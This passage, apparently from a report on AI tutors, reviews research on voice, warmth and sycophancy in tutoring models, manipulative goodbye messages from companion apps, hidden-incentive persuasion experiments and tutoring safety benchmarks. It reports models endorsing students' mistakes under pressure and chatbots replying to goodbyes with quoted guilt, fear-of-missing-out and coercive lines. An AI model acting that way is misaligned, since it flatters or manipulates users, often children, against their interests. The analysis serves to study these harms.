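The experiment probably understates the effect of the label, because Vu and colleagues did not check whether students believed what they had been told, and several students remarked that the human tutor seemed like an AI. Each student met each tutor only once, so it is unclear whether the effect would last. The researcher who played the tutor also analysed the interviews, and nobody measured learning.

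Even so, the results suggest that friendly words have less social effect on students who think a machine wrote them. Vu and colleagues cite an older experiment in which some people who believed a computer had assessed their essays discounted its praise because they thought it praised everyone. A tutor that plays on a student's affection may therefore have less influence if the student remembers that it is software. It would still have some influence, because students rated the "AI" tutor favourably on every scale.

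### Voice and the word "I"

Hills and Henkel draw on an experiment by Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), reported in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, when they discuss whether tutors should say "I". In the experiment, 1,530 American adults aged 18 to 78 received answers from a simulated language model, either as text alone or as text with speech. Speech made the system seem more human-like, while the choice between "I" and "The system" made no general difference. Speech also made people rate the answers as more accurate.

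*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that tested the same two cues on 2,165 participants aged 18 to 90. They also saw the system as more human-like and more accurate when it spoke. The use of "I" led them to rate the information as more accurate and less risky in only one context, so that effect may be due to chance or may depend on the topic. Neither experiment gives much reason to expect that changing only a tutor's pronouns would make it seem less human.

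The effect of voice on perceived accuracy is the more worrying one for teaching, because speaking an answer doesn't make it correct. Reinecke and colleagues expect human-like chatbots to make invented information harder to notice, and point out that students generally don't know how often chatbots produce it. A pupil who hears a confident explanation may be less likely to check it, though neither voice experiment tested this in a lesson.

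In the 2026 experiment, the youngest group, aged 18 to 26, saw the system as less human-like and trusted it less than older people did. But voice made the system seem more human-like to every generation, with no detectable difference in effect between them, so the young adults' scepticism did not protect them from it. It is also unclear whether children share this scepticism, which could come from experience with the technology that a seven-year-old doesn't have.

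A voice that increases trust within a few minutes does not necessarily create attachment over several weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 981 adults, with an average age of about 40, a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

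*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025), the first version of this trial's paper, reported that voice initially had some advantages over text, but that these faded with heavy use. Summaries of the trial sometimes repeat this result, though the revised abstract no longer supports it.

People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. People who trusted it more, or felt more drawn to it socially, also tended to be more dependent on it. Neither finding establishes causation. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may use a chatbot more. On average, they spent only about five minutes a day with it, so a voice could still matter for someone who uses a chatbot for hours. The link between heavier use and worse outcomes is a reason to watch for features that lengthen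 tutoring sessions, whether or not the tutor speaks.

### Warmth and accuracy

Making a tutor warmer may change the content of its answers, whereas adding a voice leaves the words the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of warmth on five models from 2024. They collected real conversations between people and chatbots, produced a warmer version of each chatbot reply that was meant to keep the same content, and trained the models on these warmer replies. The original and warm models then answered the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

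The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear instead of the truth.

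The warm models did about as well as the originals on a standard math test. A school that checked a warm tutor only by giving it equations to solve might therefore find nothing wrong, even though the tutor could still agree with a sad student's wrong answer to a problem it can solve.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes how much warmth contributes to such losses. The researchers also trained models on rewritten chatbot conversations, but compared them with models trained on the same data without the warm rewriting. Much of the loss came from the data itself, which differed from what the models had learned before. Warmth helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and the results varied between models.

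Ibrahim and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They trained three of their models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. If the conversations alone had caused the loss of accuracy, the cold models should have become less accurate too. But a direct style might itself improve accuracy and so hide some of the loss, and Ibrahim and colleagues accept that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. Both findings could hold if training on these conversations reduces accuracy somewhat, a cold style offsets that loss and a warm style adds to it. Warmth would then cause errors, but fewer than the comparison with the original models suggests.

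*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* itself provides further evidence of a trade-off. Training a model to be more empathetic through reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that score well, made it worse at recalling facts and less honest about its beliefs.

Small developers are more likely to prompt a tutor to be warm than to train a model for warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues tested such prompts on two models in their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The losses in reliability were smaller and less consistent than after training, but when the user stated a wrong belief, errors still rose by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in the other. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave agreeable and disagreeable personas to 13 small open models. Agreeableness greatly increased sycophancy in some, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and had much less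 effect in others. In a few, an explicit persona reduced sycophancy compared with a generic prompt. A developer therefore can't know how "be warm and supportive" will affect a tutor's accuracy without testing the particular model.

Memory can cause a similar problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites evidence that models agree with users more when they have a stored user profile or earlier conversation to draw on. Its own results show that other persona information given to a model also creates pressure to agree. A tutor that remembers a student's opinions and worries may therefore be less likely to contradict the student, even if nobody misuses the stored notes.

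### When a tutor gives way

Suppose a physics student thinks that an object needs a constant push to keep moving at a steady speed, and the tutor explains that without friction it needs none. The student might answer that speed is proportional to force in a thick fluid, which is true of a bead sinking through honey but doesn't make the general claim true. The student might also say that the teacher's notes contradict the tutor, or ask the tutor to stop telling them they're wrong. A good tutor would acknowledge the fluid example, the notes or the student's frustration and still correct the mistake.

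Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, argue that learning often requires "corrective friction", in which a tutor brings a misconception into the open and helps the student correct it. They call it pedagogical sycophancy when a tutor has reason to correct a mistake but endorses or blurs it after the student applies pressure. Developers commonly train language models on people's preferences between replies, which can reward agreement. Students often know too little to notice that the tutor has given way.

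To measure the problem, Kasneci and Kasneci used language models to write and check 360 misconceptions in six subjects. They combined each misconception with three kinds of pressure and three levels of student confidence. They collected 4,529 usable replies from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since replaced by newer models. The two tested models each gave way in about 14% of their replies, but under different kinds of pressure.

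| What the student does | GPT-5.2 gives way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Defends the mistake with technical ideas from another context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Cites notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asks the tutor not to say they're wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The two models gave way about equally often overall, but GPT-5.2 was about twice as likely to do so when anxious pupils pleaded with it. A school that saw only the overall figure would miss this difference. Sounding more confident made little difference to how often GPT-5.2 gave way. Claude gave way most often, at 27%, when a tentative student used technical ideas from another context, so a hesitant student may get less correction than an assertive one.

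The true rates of sycophancy could be higher. Kasneci and Kasneci had GPT-5.2 and Claude judge every reply, and GPT-5.2 rated none of its own as sycophantic. The researchers settled the 530 disagreements and counted 520 of those replies as sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found 10 of them sycophantic. If the judges missed the same share of all the replies they both passed, the overall rate would be closer to 23% than 14%, although a sample of 98 allows only a rough estimate. People can also find these replies hard to judge, because a kind reply that corrects a mistake can use many of the same words as one that gives in to it.

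Blunt feedback can make a student give up, so softening a correction is sometimes wise. Kasneci and Kasneci accept this and do not count a reply as sycophantic merely because it is gentle or cautious. However, the benchmark scores only the reply straight after the pressure, so it doesn't show whether a tutor would have reassured the student first and then returned to the mistake. This makes the rates less certain for the most emotional cases. No students took part, so the experiment doesn't show that the misconceptions would have lasted. It also didn't vary the tutors' warmth. The reason to think that a warmer tutor would give way more often comes from the warmth-training experiments, which did not involve lessons.

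Newer models still have the problem, at least outside tutoring. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations. With an ordinary prompt, they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven then failed more often to acknowledge the user's feelings appropriately. On a subset of the conversations, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased such failures in two of the four models tested.

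A vendor could presumably write an instruction that made a tutor more sycophantic. Students might well enjoy such a tutor, and the vendor would not be able to tell from their ratings that the tutor had stopped correcting them.

### Children

The experiments on voice, pronouns and the "AI" label all tested adults, and those on warmth and sycophancy tested only models. The broadest evidence on children is the systematic review *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, which covers 35 studies, published between 2022 and August 2025, of people under 18 interacting with chatbots based on language models. The reviewers grouped children's remarks, observations of their behaviour, and reports from parents and experts into themes.

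The review interprets the results with a psychological theory that gives three reasons why people anthropomorphise things: knowledge about humans comes readily to mind, people want to predict what a thing will do, and they want company. It matches a design feature to each reason: a human-like persona brings knowledge about humans to mind, help that adapts to the child prompts the child to work out how the chatbot behaves, and supportive companionship meets the desire for company. The review adds non-human characters, such as the penguins and trees mentioned earlier, as a fourth driver. It also suggests that coherent conversation can be enough to make a chatbot seem human, whatever it looks like.

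Two of the four drivers, adaptive help and support, are ordinary parts of good tutoring, so a child could still treat the tutor as a person even if a school removed its name, face and voice.

The reviewers found five kinds of consequence. Children formed various social ties with chatbots, used them to explore social boundaries, and responded to them in socially and morally contradictory ways. They also showed "dual consciousness", knowing that the chatbot was a machine but relating to it as if it were a person. Simply telling a child that the tutor is an AI therefore seems a weak safeguard, since the child may already know. Finally, children explained breakdowns in the conversation as if the chatbot were human. A child who thinks a tutor gave an odd answer because it was tired may feel sorry for the tutor instead of doubting the answer.

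Because the review groups themes and does not pool effect sizes, it can't show how common or strong these responses are. It also does not establish that any one feature caused them, since a chatbot in a typical study has a persona, adapts to the child and offers support all at once. The reviewers call for longer studies and for designs suited to different stages of development. They draw on a theory that the youngest users treat AI as a social peer, older children understand what it is for, and adolescents can reason about how it works. If this theory is right, results from adults would understate the effects on young children more than those on teenagers, but the theory does not provide measurements of either.

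| Trait | Evidence so far | Still to test with children |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Adults see the system as more human-like and more accurate, with no significant effect on loneliness or dependence over four weeks | Whether pupils accept more wrong answers when they hear them |
| "I" instead of "The system" | No consistent effect on adults | Whether young children respond to the wording as adults do |
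| A human-like identity | Better learning in one small experiment | Whether the benefit appears in schools and outlasts the novelty |
| Warmth | More errors and sycophancy after training, though warmth's share of the loss is in dispute | Whether pupils go on believing mistakes that a warm tutor endorses |
| Memory of the user | More agreement with the user | Whether pupils grow more attached to a tutor that remembers them |
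| A human label | Perhaps a stronger sense of connection, with no difference in how competent students feel | Whether an "AI" label weakens a child's attachment |

Researchers could run several of these tests within ordinary lessons. The Tennessee trial of Khanmigo has already randomly assigned middle-school students to a tutor. A similar trial could give half the students a warm version and half a neutral one, then test them again a month later. Attachment is harder to study this way because no school should assign a child to the heavy use that was associated with the worst outcomes in adults. Researchers will probably have to follow children who already use tutors heavily, and it will be hard to separate the tutor's effects from whatever led those children to use it so much.

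## Emotional pressure and hidden persuasion in commercial tutoring

A vendor that judges its tutor by minutes of use may not notice when the tutor starts pressing students to stay. This can happen even if nobody at the company writes a manipulative line, because the language model generates the lines and the company, by selecting for longer use, can end up favoring manipulative ones.

### How a tutor drifts into pressure

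Suppose a company sells an AI tutor to families by subscription, with a more expensive plan for heavy users. The team wants to improve what the tutor says when a student has to go. The language model learned from human writing, which contains plenty of clingy goodbyes, so some of the farewells it proposes are clingy too. The team tries each version on some of its students and scores it with a formula in which w is the value of an extra minute:

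score = learning + w × extra minutes

In this invented example, a plain goodbye scores 1.0 for learning and adds no minutes of use. A guilt appeal, such as "Already? I'll be so lonely", scores 0.8 for learning, perhaps because tired students remember less, and adds 6 minutes. If each added minute contributes w to the total score, the guilt appeal scores higher when 0.8 + 6w is greater than 1.0, which happens when w is above about 0.033. At that weight, 30 extra minutes count as much as the full learning score from a plain goodbye.

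Few teams would knowingly accept that trade, but a subtler farewell wins at a much smaller w. Suppose "Before you go, there's a trick I haven't shown you" scores 0.95 for learning and adds 5 minutes. It beats the plain goodbye once w exceeds 0.01.

| Farewell | Learning | Extra minutes | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 0.02 | Score if w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
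| Guilt appeal | 0.80 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| Curiosity hook | 0.95 | 5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.20 |

Companies seldom write down a weight. A team might keep whichever farewell yields the most minutes, after checking that quiz results haven't fallen. If the quiz is too crude to distinguish 0.8 from 1.0, all three farewells look equally good for learning, and the guilt appeal scores highest for any positive w.

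A rule against guilt appeals would help, but only partly. If the company rejects every farewell that mentions loneliness, it will end up selecting the curiosity hook instead, or whatever else works and isn't covered by the rule. The same thing can happen with sales if the company selects for the chance that a family upgrades rather than for extra minutes.

Some experiments suggest that giving a chatbot a goal can be enough to produce manipulation, even without instructions on how to manipulate. *The Hidden Puppet Master* cites one in which chatbots with hidden objectives moved people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. Chatbots given only the objective were nearly as effective as those also given explicit psychological strategies. The paper cites another experiment, using conversations generated by language models, in which manipulation often appeared even when the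 prompts seemed benign.

### Farewells on companion apps

The most detailed evidence on goodbyes comes from companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since they could just close the app. They searched three collections of conversations for 60 common farewell expressions. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained one, and the share rose above half in some of the longest. A goodbye therefore signals that a user is about to leave, and the most engaged users are disproportionately likely to say one.

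The researchers then audited six popular apps, collecting 200 farewells from each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people coded the chatbot's next reply, with very high agreement. The farewells were all simulated, although the abstract calls them "1,200 real farewells".

The rates of manipulative replies were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app included as a contrast, produced none. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

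| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that press for an answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | Writes as if the user needs permission to leave | 13% |
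| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

These replies came after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship. But the audit can't show that anyone designed them. De Freitas and colleagues say it is unknown whether such replies come from developers' prompts, training, or attempts to optimise the model. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random. A character written as a jealous lover might well object to a goodbye, but a tutor would have less reason to play such a part.

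Flourish produced no manipulative replies in 200 trials, so its true rate is probably below about 1.5% if the trials were independent. The reason for its low rate is much less certain. Flourish is a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), focuses on wellbeing, and had no paid extras at the time. Any of these could explain the difference, as could its choice of language model or prompt. The five other apps all sold premium features, but their rates ranged from 13.5% to 59%, so selling such features doesn't by itself determine how often an app replies manipulatively to a goodbye.

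### What the farewells did to people

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effects in three experiments with American adults. They report 3,300 participants in the abstract, but the final samples add up to 3,458.

In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a GPT-4 companion. The software then told them to send a farewell, and Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies modelled on the audit. An "End Conversation" button appeared, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to 10 more minutes. Those who stayed received extra pay, but they hadn't known about it beforehand.

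| Jessie's reply | Average time after the reply | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "Goodbye and take care" | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Coercive restraint: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
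| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

Every manipulative reply increased time, messages and words, the three measures of engagement. The headline figure of "up to 14×" refers to messages, which rose from 0.23 to 3.60. Time rose about fivefold, or by 82 seconds on average. That is a small increase for one conversation, but it adds up for a company with millions of them.

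The experiment also suggests how easily a vendor could find such a farewell. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. The effect on time was 1.02 standard deviations for the fear-of-missing-out reply, which would take about 15 people per group to detect, and 0.38 for emotional neglect, which would take about 110. If the farewell also reduced learning by 0.05 standard deviations, detecting that would take about 6,400 students per group, more than a small tutoring company may have.

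De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt when Jessie replied, then tested which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for some of it after the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not for the extra time, perhaps because people sent an angry reply and then left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect.

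The evidence about these feelings is weaker than the evidence about engagement. The researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, and participants reported their feelings only after the conversation had ended. Someone who had stayed to chat might have inferred that they were curious. As the researchers point out, the absence of guilt may also reflect the setting, because few people feel they owe much to a chatbot after 15 minutes. A child who has used the same tutor all year could feel differently.

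The transcripts suggest that politeness also keeps people in the conversation. The researchers coded 250 conversations in which people had answered the manipulative reply. About 43% of these people responded politely, and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. Even after the coercive reply, some offered to come back later, and one suggested a time in the evening. Schools spend years teaching children not to walk away while a teacher is talking, so politeness might be even more likely to keep a student in a tutoring session.

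The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the fear-of-missing-out reply with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The fear-of-missing-out reply increased engagement about equally at both lengths, raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale, and left enjoyment unchanged. The tactic seems to need very little rapport, at least over this range. Neither experiment tested adolescents or followed anyone beyond a single session. Participants also said goodbye on the software's instruction, so the results may differ for people who actually need to leave.

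### The cost to the firm

Manipulation can put customers off, so vendors have some reason to avoid it. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange in which a user says goodbye to a fictional app's chatbot and it replies. They rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to speak badly of it.

| Reply | Would stop using the app | Would speak badly of it |
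|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 43 | 36 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 |
| Pressure to respond | 60 | 52 |
| Emotional neglect | 70 | 62 |
| Coercive restraint | 74 | 67 |

The needy and coercive replies also made people more inclined to hold the company legally liable and to think it deserved to be sued. The fear-of-missing-out reply had no significant effect on any of these measures, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The reply that kept people longest therefore harmed the company least, which weakens the hope that the market will discipline vendors.

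These are intentions about an imaginary app, and people often keep using products they complain about. But Jessie did draw some real backlash after the first experiment, when a participant posted a screenshot of its farewell on Reddit and others there called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive".

The penalty would probably be weaker in tutoring. Companion users experience the pressure and pay the bill themselves, but a student whose school chose the tutor can't cancel it, and a parent who pays for a home subscription doesn't usually see the farewell. The parent may see a weekly report of minutes studied, where the extra time looks like diligence.

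### Hidden incentives

An AI tutor could steer a student during an ordinary conversation about which course to take or whether to pay for extra help. *The Hidden Puppet Master* examines this kind of influence using PUPPET, a taxonomy of emotional manipulation in conversations with chatbots.

PUPPET identifies manipulation by how well the system hides its aim, which weaknesses it exploits and how closely it tailors the influence to the person. The weaknesses can be emotional, such as susceptibility to guilt or flattery; social, such as deference to authority or fear of falling behind peers; or lapses of attention, such as accepting a default. PUPPET judges how wrong the manipulation is by who benefits, how vulnerable the user is, whether the user can reverse the decision, and how much more power the other side has. A tutor that steers a 12-year-old does badly on at least two of these criteria,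 because the child is vulnerable and has less power.

The accompanying experiment had 1,035 participants from the United States and Britain, with an average age of 42. Each chose an everyday question about education or career, money, privacy, health or relationships, and discussed it with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns. In four of the six versions, the model had instructions to pursue a hidden incentive without letting the user notice. The harmful incentives were to make the user dependent, put productivity above wellbeing, extract personal data, encourage spending, or promote a particular worldview. Each had a prosocial counterpart, such as encouraging real-world support or pointing out cheaper options. A tutor could plausibly have any of the five harmful incentives.

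At each turn, the software randomly selected three tactics, one for each kind of weakness, and the model could use one or none. In half of the versions, the model also received a profile of the user's personality, values and background. In the two remaining versions, the model had no hidden incentive and was instructed to be neutral.

Participants rated, from 0 to 100, their agreement with a statement related to the incentive before and after the conversation. The researchers counted a shift toward the incentive as positive.

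| Model's instructions | Average change with a profile | Average change without a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful hidden incentive | 10.38 | 9.70 |
| Prosocial hidden incentive | −0.36 | −2.77 |
| Neutral | −0.50 | 3.45 |

The harmful incentives moved people by about 10 points, while the prosocial ones had no reliable effect. Together, the four manipulative versions had a small effect of 0.20 standard deviations compared with the neutral ones, but this figure averages the harmful and prosocial incentives. Based on the figures in the table, the harmful versions alone had an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

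The paper's explanation for this result is that most people already agree with advice such as "get enough rest", so they have little room to move towards it, whereas a harmful incentive pushes them towards something they initially resist. The result does not show that bad causes are inherently more persuasive. An experiment that matched people's starting beliefs could test the paper's explanation.

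The profile made no significant difference, even though human raters found the conversations that used one clearly more personal. GPT-4o may already have learned enough from the conversation. This suggests that limiting the data a vendor stores would not prevent it from steering students. But the profile came from a questionnaire. A tutor could record over a year which kinds of encouragement worked on a student, and the experiment did not include that kind of record.

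A smaller replication used Gemini 2.5 Flash with 115 people. The average size of the belief changes was almost identical, at 15.8 points against 15.7. That comparison ignores the direction of the changes and pools all six versions, so it is little help in judging whether harmful incentives would again have the larger effect.

The researchers also asked language models to predict each person's final belief from the transcript and their starting belief. When the models had no profile of the person, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46. A regulator could use such predictions to flag conversations for review, but a vendor could also use them to choose the reply most likely to change a student's mind, without waiting for the student's reaction.

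### Reminders from a language app

Duolingo's post *hi its duo the ai behind the meme* explains how the language-learning app, whose owl mascot is famous for its persistence, chooses the daily reminders it sends to bring learners back. The company acknowledges that most people who dismiss a reminder have "probably felt a bit guilty".

The company's staff write the reminders, and the software used to choose among them at random. The newer system uses a bandit algorithm, which tries different reminders, tracks which ones lead to completed lessons, and gradually favours those that work best. The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines, because a gambler could use the same method to find the machine that pays the most.

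Choosing between reminders is harder than choosing between slot machines for two reasons. First, some reminders suit only certain learners, such as those with a long streak (an unbroken run of daily practice). These learners tend to do a lesson whatever the message, so their reminders would look more effective than they are. Duolingo therefore compares each reminder only with others that it sent to the same type of learner. Second, learners tire of repetition, so the software lowers the score of a reminder that someone has seen recently, then gradually raises it again following the forgetting curve that the company uses for vocabulary.

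Suppose, with invented numbers, that reminder A raises lesson completion by 1.5 percentage points compared with similar messages, and reminder B raises it by 1.0. The software subtracts a penalty of 1 point just after a learner sees a reminder, and the penalty halves every week. When the learner sees A, its score falls to 0.5, so the software ranks B higher if the learner hasn't seen B lately. A's score rises to 1.0 after one week and 1.25 after two, so A then ranks higher again.

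This procedure takes no account of emotion. If A makes people feel guilty and B is cheerful, the algorithm will favour A wherever guilt produces more lessons. Guilt may not do so everywhere. The plain "Time for [language]" reminder worked very well for people learning Chinese but was usually not the best one for people learning English.

Duolingo developed the system from about 200 million reminders and says that, within weeks, more learners were completing lessons more often. It has released the data on its research site, Duolingo Research, including which reminder each user received and whether the user "converted" within two hours. The release is a small example of dual use, because the data can help outsiders study how the system works but could also help a competitor build one.

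Deconstructor of Fun, a site that analyses the games business, describes a wider set of motives in Duolingo's notifications, including keeping a streak, competing in a league, belonging with friends, completing a badge and winning a prize. By this account, Duolingo appeals to whichever motive a user has invested in most and rotates its messages so that users don't tire of any of them. Some messages come from characters with distinct personas. This is an outsider's reading of the product and doesn't establish how users respond to each motive.

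The reward in Duolingo's system, a completed lesson, is a better measure than minutes of use, because someone who completes a lesson has at least practised. Regular practice is also what most learners signed up for, and a reminder can help them do what they already want to do. But counting completed lessons doesn't separate learners who were glad of the reminder from those who gave in to it. The company could ask learners a month later whether they wanted the reminders, and include their answers in the reward.

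Duolingo's staff write every reminder and test new ones on a small number of learners, so they can read the whole list and delete any line they find distasteful. A language-model tutor that composes its own farewells has no such list, so its vendor would have to search the logs for distasteful lines that nobody had anticipated.

### What tests of tutors catch

Most tests of AI tutors check whether the answers are right or the content is toxic. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tests for harm specific to teaching. The benchmark covers 48 risks in 11 categories, including doing the student's thinking, reinforcing mistakes and discouraging curiosity. For example, a student trying to solve 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A tutor that replies with the full solution is correct and clear, but removes any need for the student to think.

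The benchmark has 3,135 single questions and 2,820 longer conversations in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In the longer ones, the student's messages become steadily more insistent over five to eight turns. In one conversation about the price of socks, the student asks for an explanation, then for step-by-step help, then for the answer, and finally for the tutor to do the problem. Hazra and colleagues tested ten models with downloadable weights and GPT-5-mini. Three other language models judged the replies by majority vote. The researchers compared a sample of these judgements with human ones and found substantial agreement.

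According to the paper, every model had a harm rate above 60% in at least five categories on single questions. The largest change in the longer conversations was in "pedagogical relationship" risk, which covers too much trust in the tutor, loss of independence and emotional attachment. Its average rate rose from 17.7% to 77.8%, and GPT-5-mini's rate in physics rose from 8.7% to 92.9%. A school that tested a tutor with a few separate questions would have had little warning of this risk.

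The longer conversations also used different questions and put more pressure on the tutor, so the jump doesn't show that length alone causes harm. The researchers used a language model to write the student's messages in advance, so the student keeps saying "I'm stuck" even after a good explanation, when a real student might have understood. Newer models may do better, although larger models weren't consistently safer in the one family compared at several sizes. One category, false or misleading information, fell from 60.5% to 11.9% in the longer conversations.

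The more serious gap for commercial pressure is that none of the benchmark's 48 risks covers a tutor that pushes students for more time, money or personal information. A tutor could pass every test and still beg students not to log off. In the benchmark's conversations, the student wants something from the tutor, usually the answer, and the tutor fails by giving in, which is related to sycophancy. Emotional attachment is the closest risk, but a tutor could produce attachment without exploiting it, or sell an upgrade to a student who feels none.

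A better test could combine the two methods. The tester would run the same lesson several hundred times, half with the vendor's ordinary instructions and half with those instructions plus one to improve retention. The student would say goodbye in some runs, and in others would mention being short of money or hint at trouble at home. The difference between the two halves would show how readily the model pressures students when given a business goal.

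Parents' groups could run a simpler version on a tutor or a talking toy without seeing its instructions. They would only need to hold a short conversation, say goodbye, write down the reply and repeat with new accounts. They should use a child's wording and, for a toy, a child's voice, since the software may respond differently to adults. A few dozen trials would reveal manipulative replies as common as those on PolyBuzz or Talkie, but they would need several hundred to rule out rare ones.

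### From companions to tutors

Brookings' *5 lessons from teachers on the risks of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) places the risk of emotional manipulation mainly outside purpose-built teaching tools. A task force at Brookings, an American think tank, found this risk in "wide" AI use, in which students use tools that were not designed for children or for learning. The article contrasts this with "narrow" uses, such as translating a text or planning a lesson. It also reports that the Alberta Teachers' Association in Canada wants schools to keep out products that simulate friendship, counselling or intimate relationships, though eight in ten of the province's teachers regularly use AI.

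The farewell audit gives some support to this view, since the app designed for wellbeing was the only one that never pressured its users. A tutor's instructions also keep it focused on the lesson, and it is hard to see why a fractions tutor would pretend to grab a student by the arm. The companion apps' average of 37% is therefore a poor estimate of how often tutors manipulate students, and the true figure could be far lower.

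The boundary between the two kinds of tool is less clear than the argument requires. In an interview with Brookings, Phil McRae of the teachers' association acknowledged that the association has not yet decided whether general-purpose chatbots count if a user can prompt them to simulate a relationship. Many tutors run on the same models as those chatbots. *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025) compared ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Pi with the companion apps Character.AI and Replika in early 2025. One researcher held ten conversations with each, on topics ranging from the weather to whether the chatbot found her attractive. Warm, affirming language was common across the systems. Claude, for instance, told a user who felt lonely, "I'm here for you".

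One person's reading of 60 conversations can't measure how often this happens, and Bhat and Long did not test goodbyes. Warmth is also not the same as manipulation. But their audit shows that general assistants already used the emotional vocabulary of AI companions, so a tutoring company wouldn't have to add it.

Another objection to the Brookings view is that a company can design a product for learning and still earn more when students stay longer, come back more often or upgrade. De Freitas and colleagues list subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising as the ways companion apps make money, and tutors can use all three. Duolingo is designed for learning, and it has built a system to find the message that brings each person back. This shows that a company with an educational purpose can also optimise for return visits, though it doesn't make Duolingo's reminders manipulative.

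A vendor's incentive to prolong conversations depends on how it is paid. Every reply from a language model costs the vendor money to generate, so if a family pays a flat monthly fee, an extra hour of conversation reduces profit unless it makes the family more likely to renew. A vendor that charges by the message or sells advertising gains from the hour directly. With a school licence, the vendor has a reason to increase usage if the school looks at usage when deciding whether to renew, but a reason to let a tired student stop if the school looks at test results. Schools, and parents who choose between pricing plans, therefore have more influence over these incentives than they may realise.

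The findings on how manipulative farewells affect people probably apply to tutors better than the findings on how often companion apps use them. The people who talked to the chatbot Jessie were ordinary members of a survey panel who were not already attached to it, and the most effective reply worked after five minutes. That reply relied on curiosity, which tutors try to arouse anyway. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" would sound natural at the end of a lesson. Students may be even more susceptible, because they have reason to think that whatever the tutor adds will be in the exam.

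Longer sessions are also harder to judge in tutoring than in companion apps. Keeping someone for ten more minutes with a companion they were trying to leave is hard to defend, but a student may need ten more minutes of algebra, and good teachers often ask students to try one more problem. A tutor that does this for the student's benefit should press hardest when the student is close to understanding, and stop when the student has finished or is exhausted. If the tutor is designed to increase engagement, it will press whichever students are most likely to give in. Vendors could tell these patterns apart using logs they already hold.

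## How tutors infer, record and report what students feel and do

A tutor's logs could show its vendor which students the tutor pressures most. They also hold much of what a school, a parent or a stranger might want to know about a child. Teaching requires some data at each stage, from the signals the software collects to the reports adults read, but usually less than the equipment can supply.

### Signals

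| Signal | What teaching needs | What goes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
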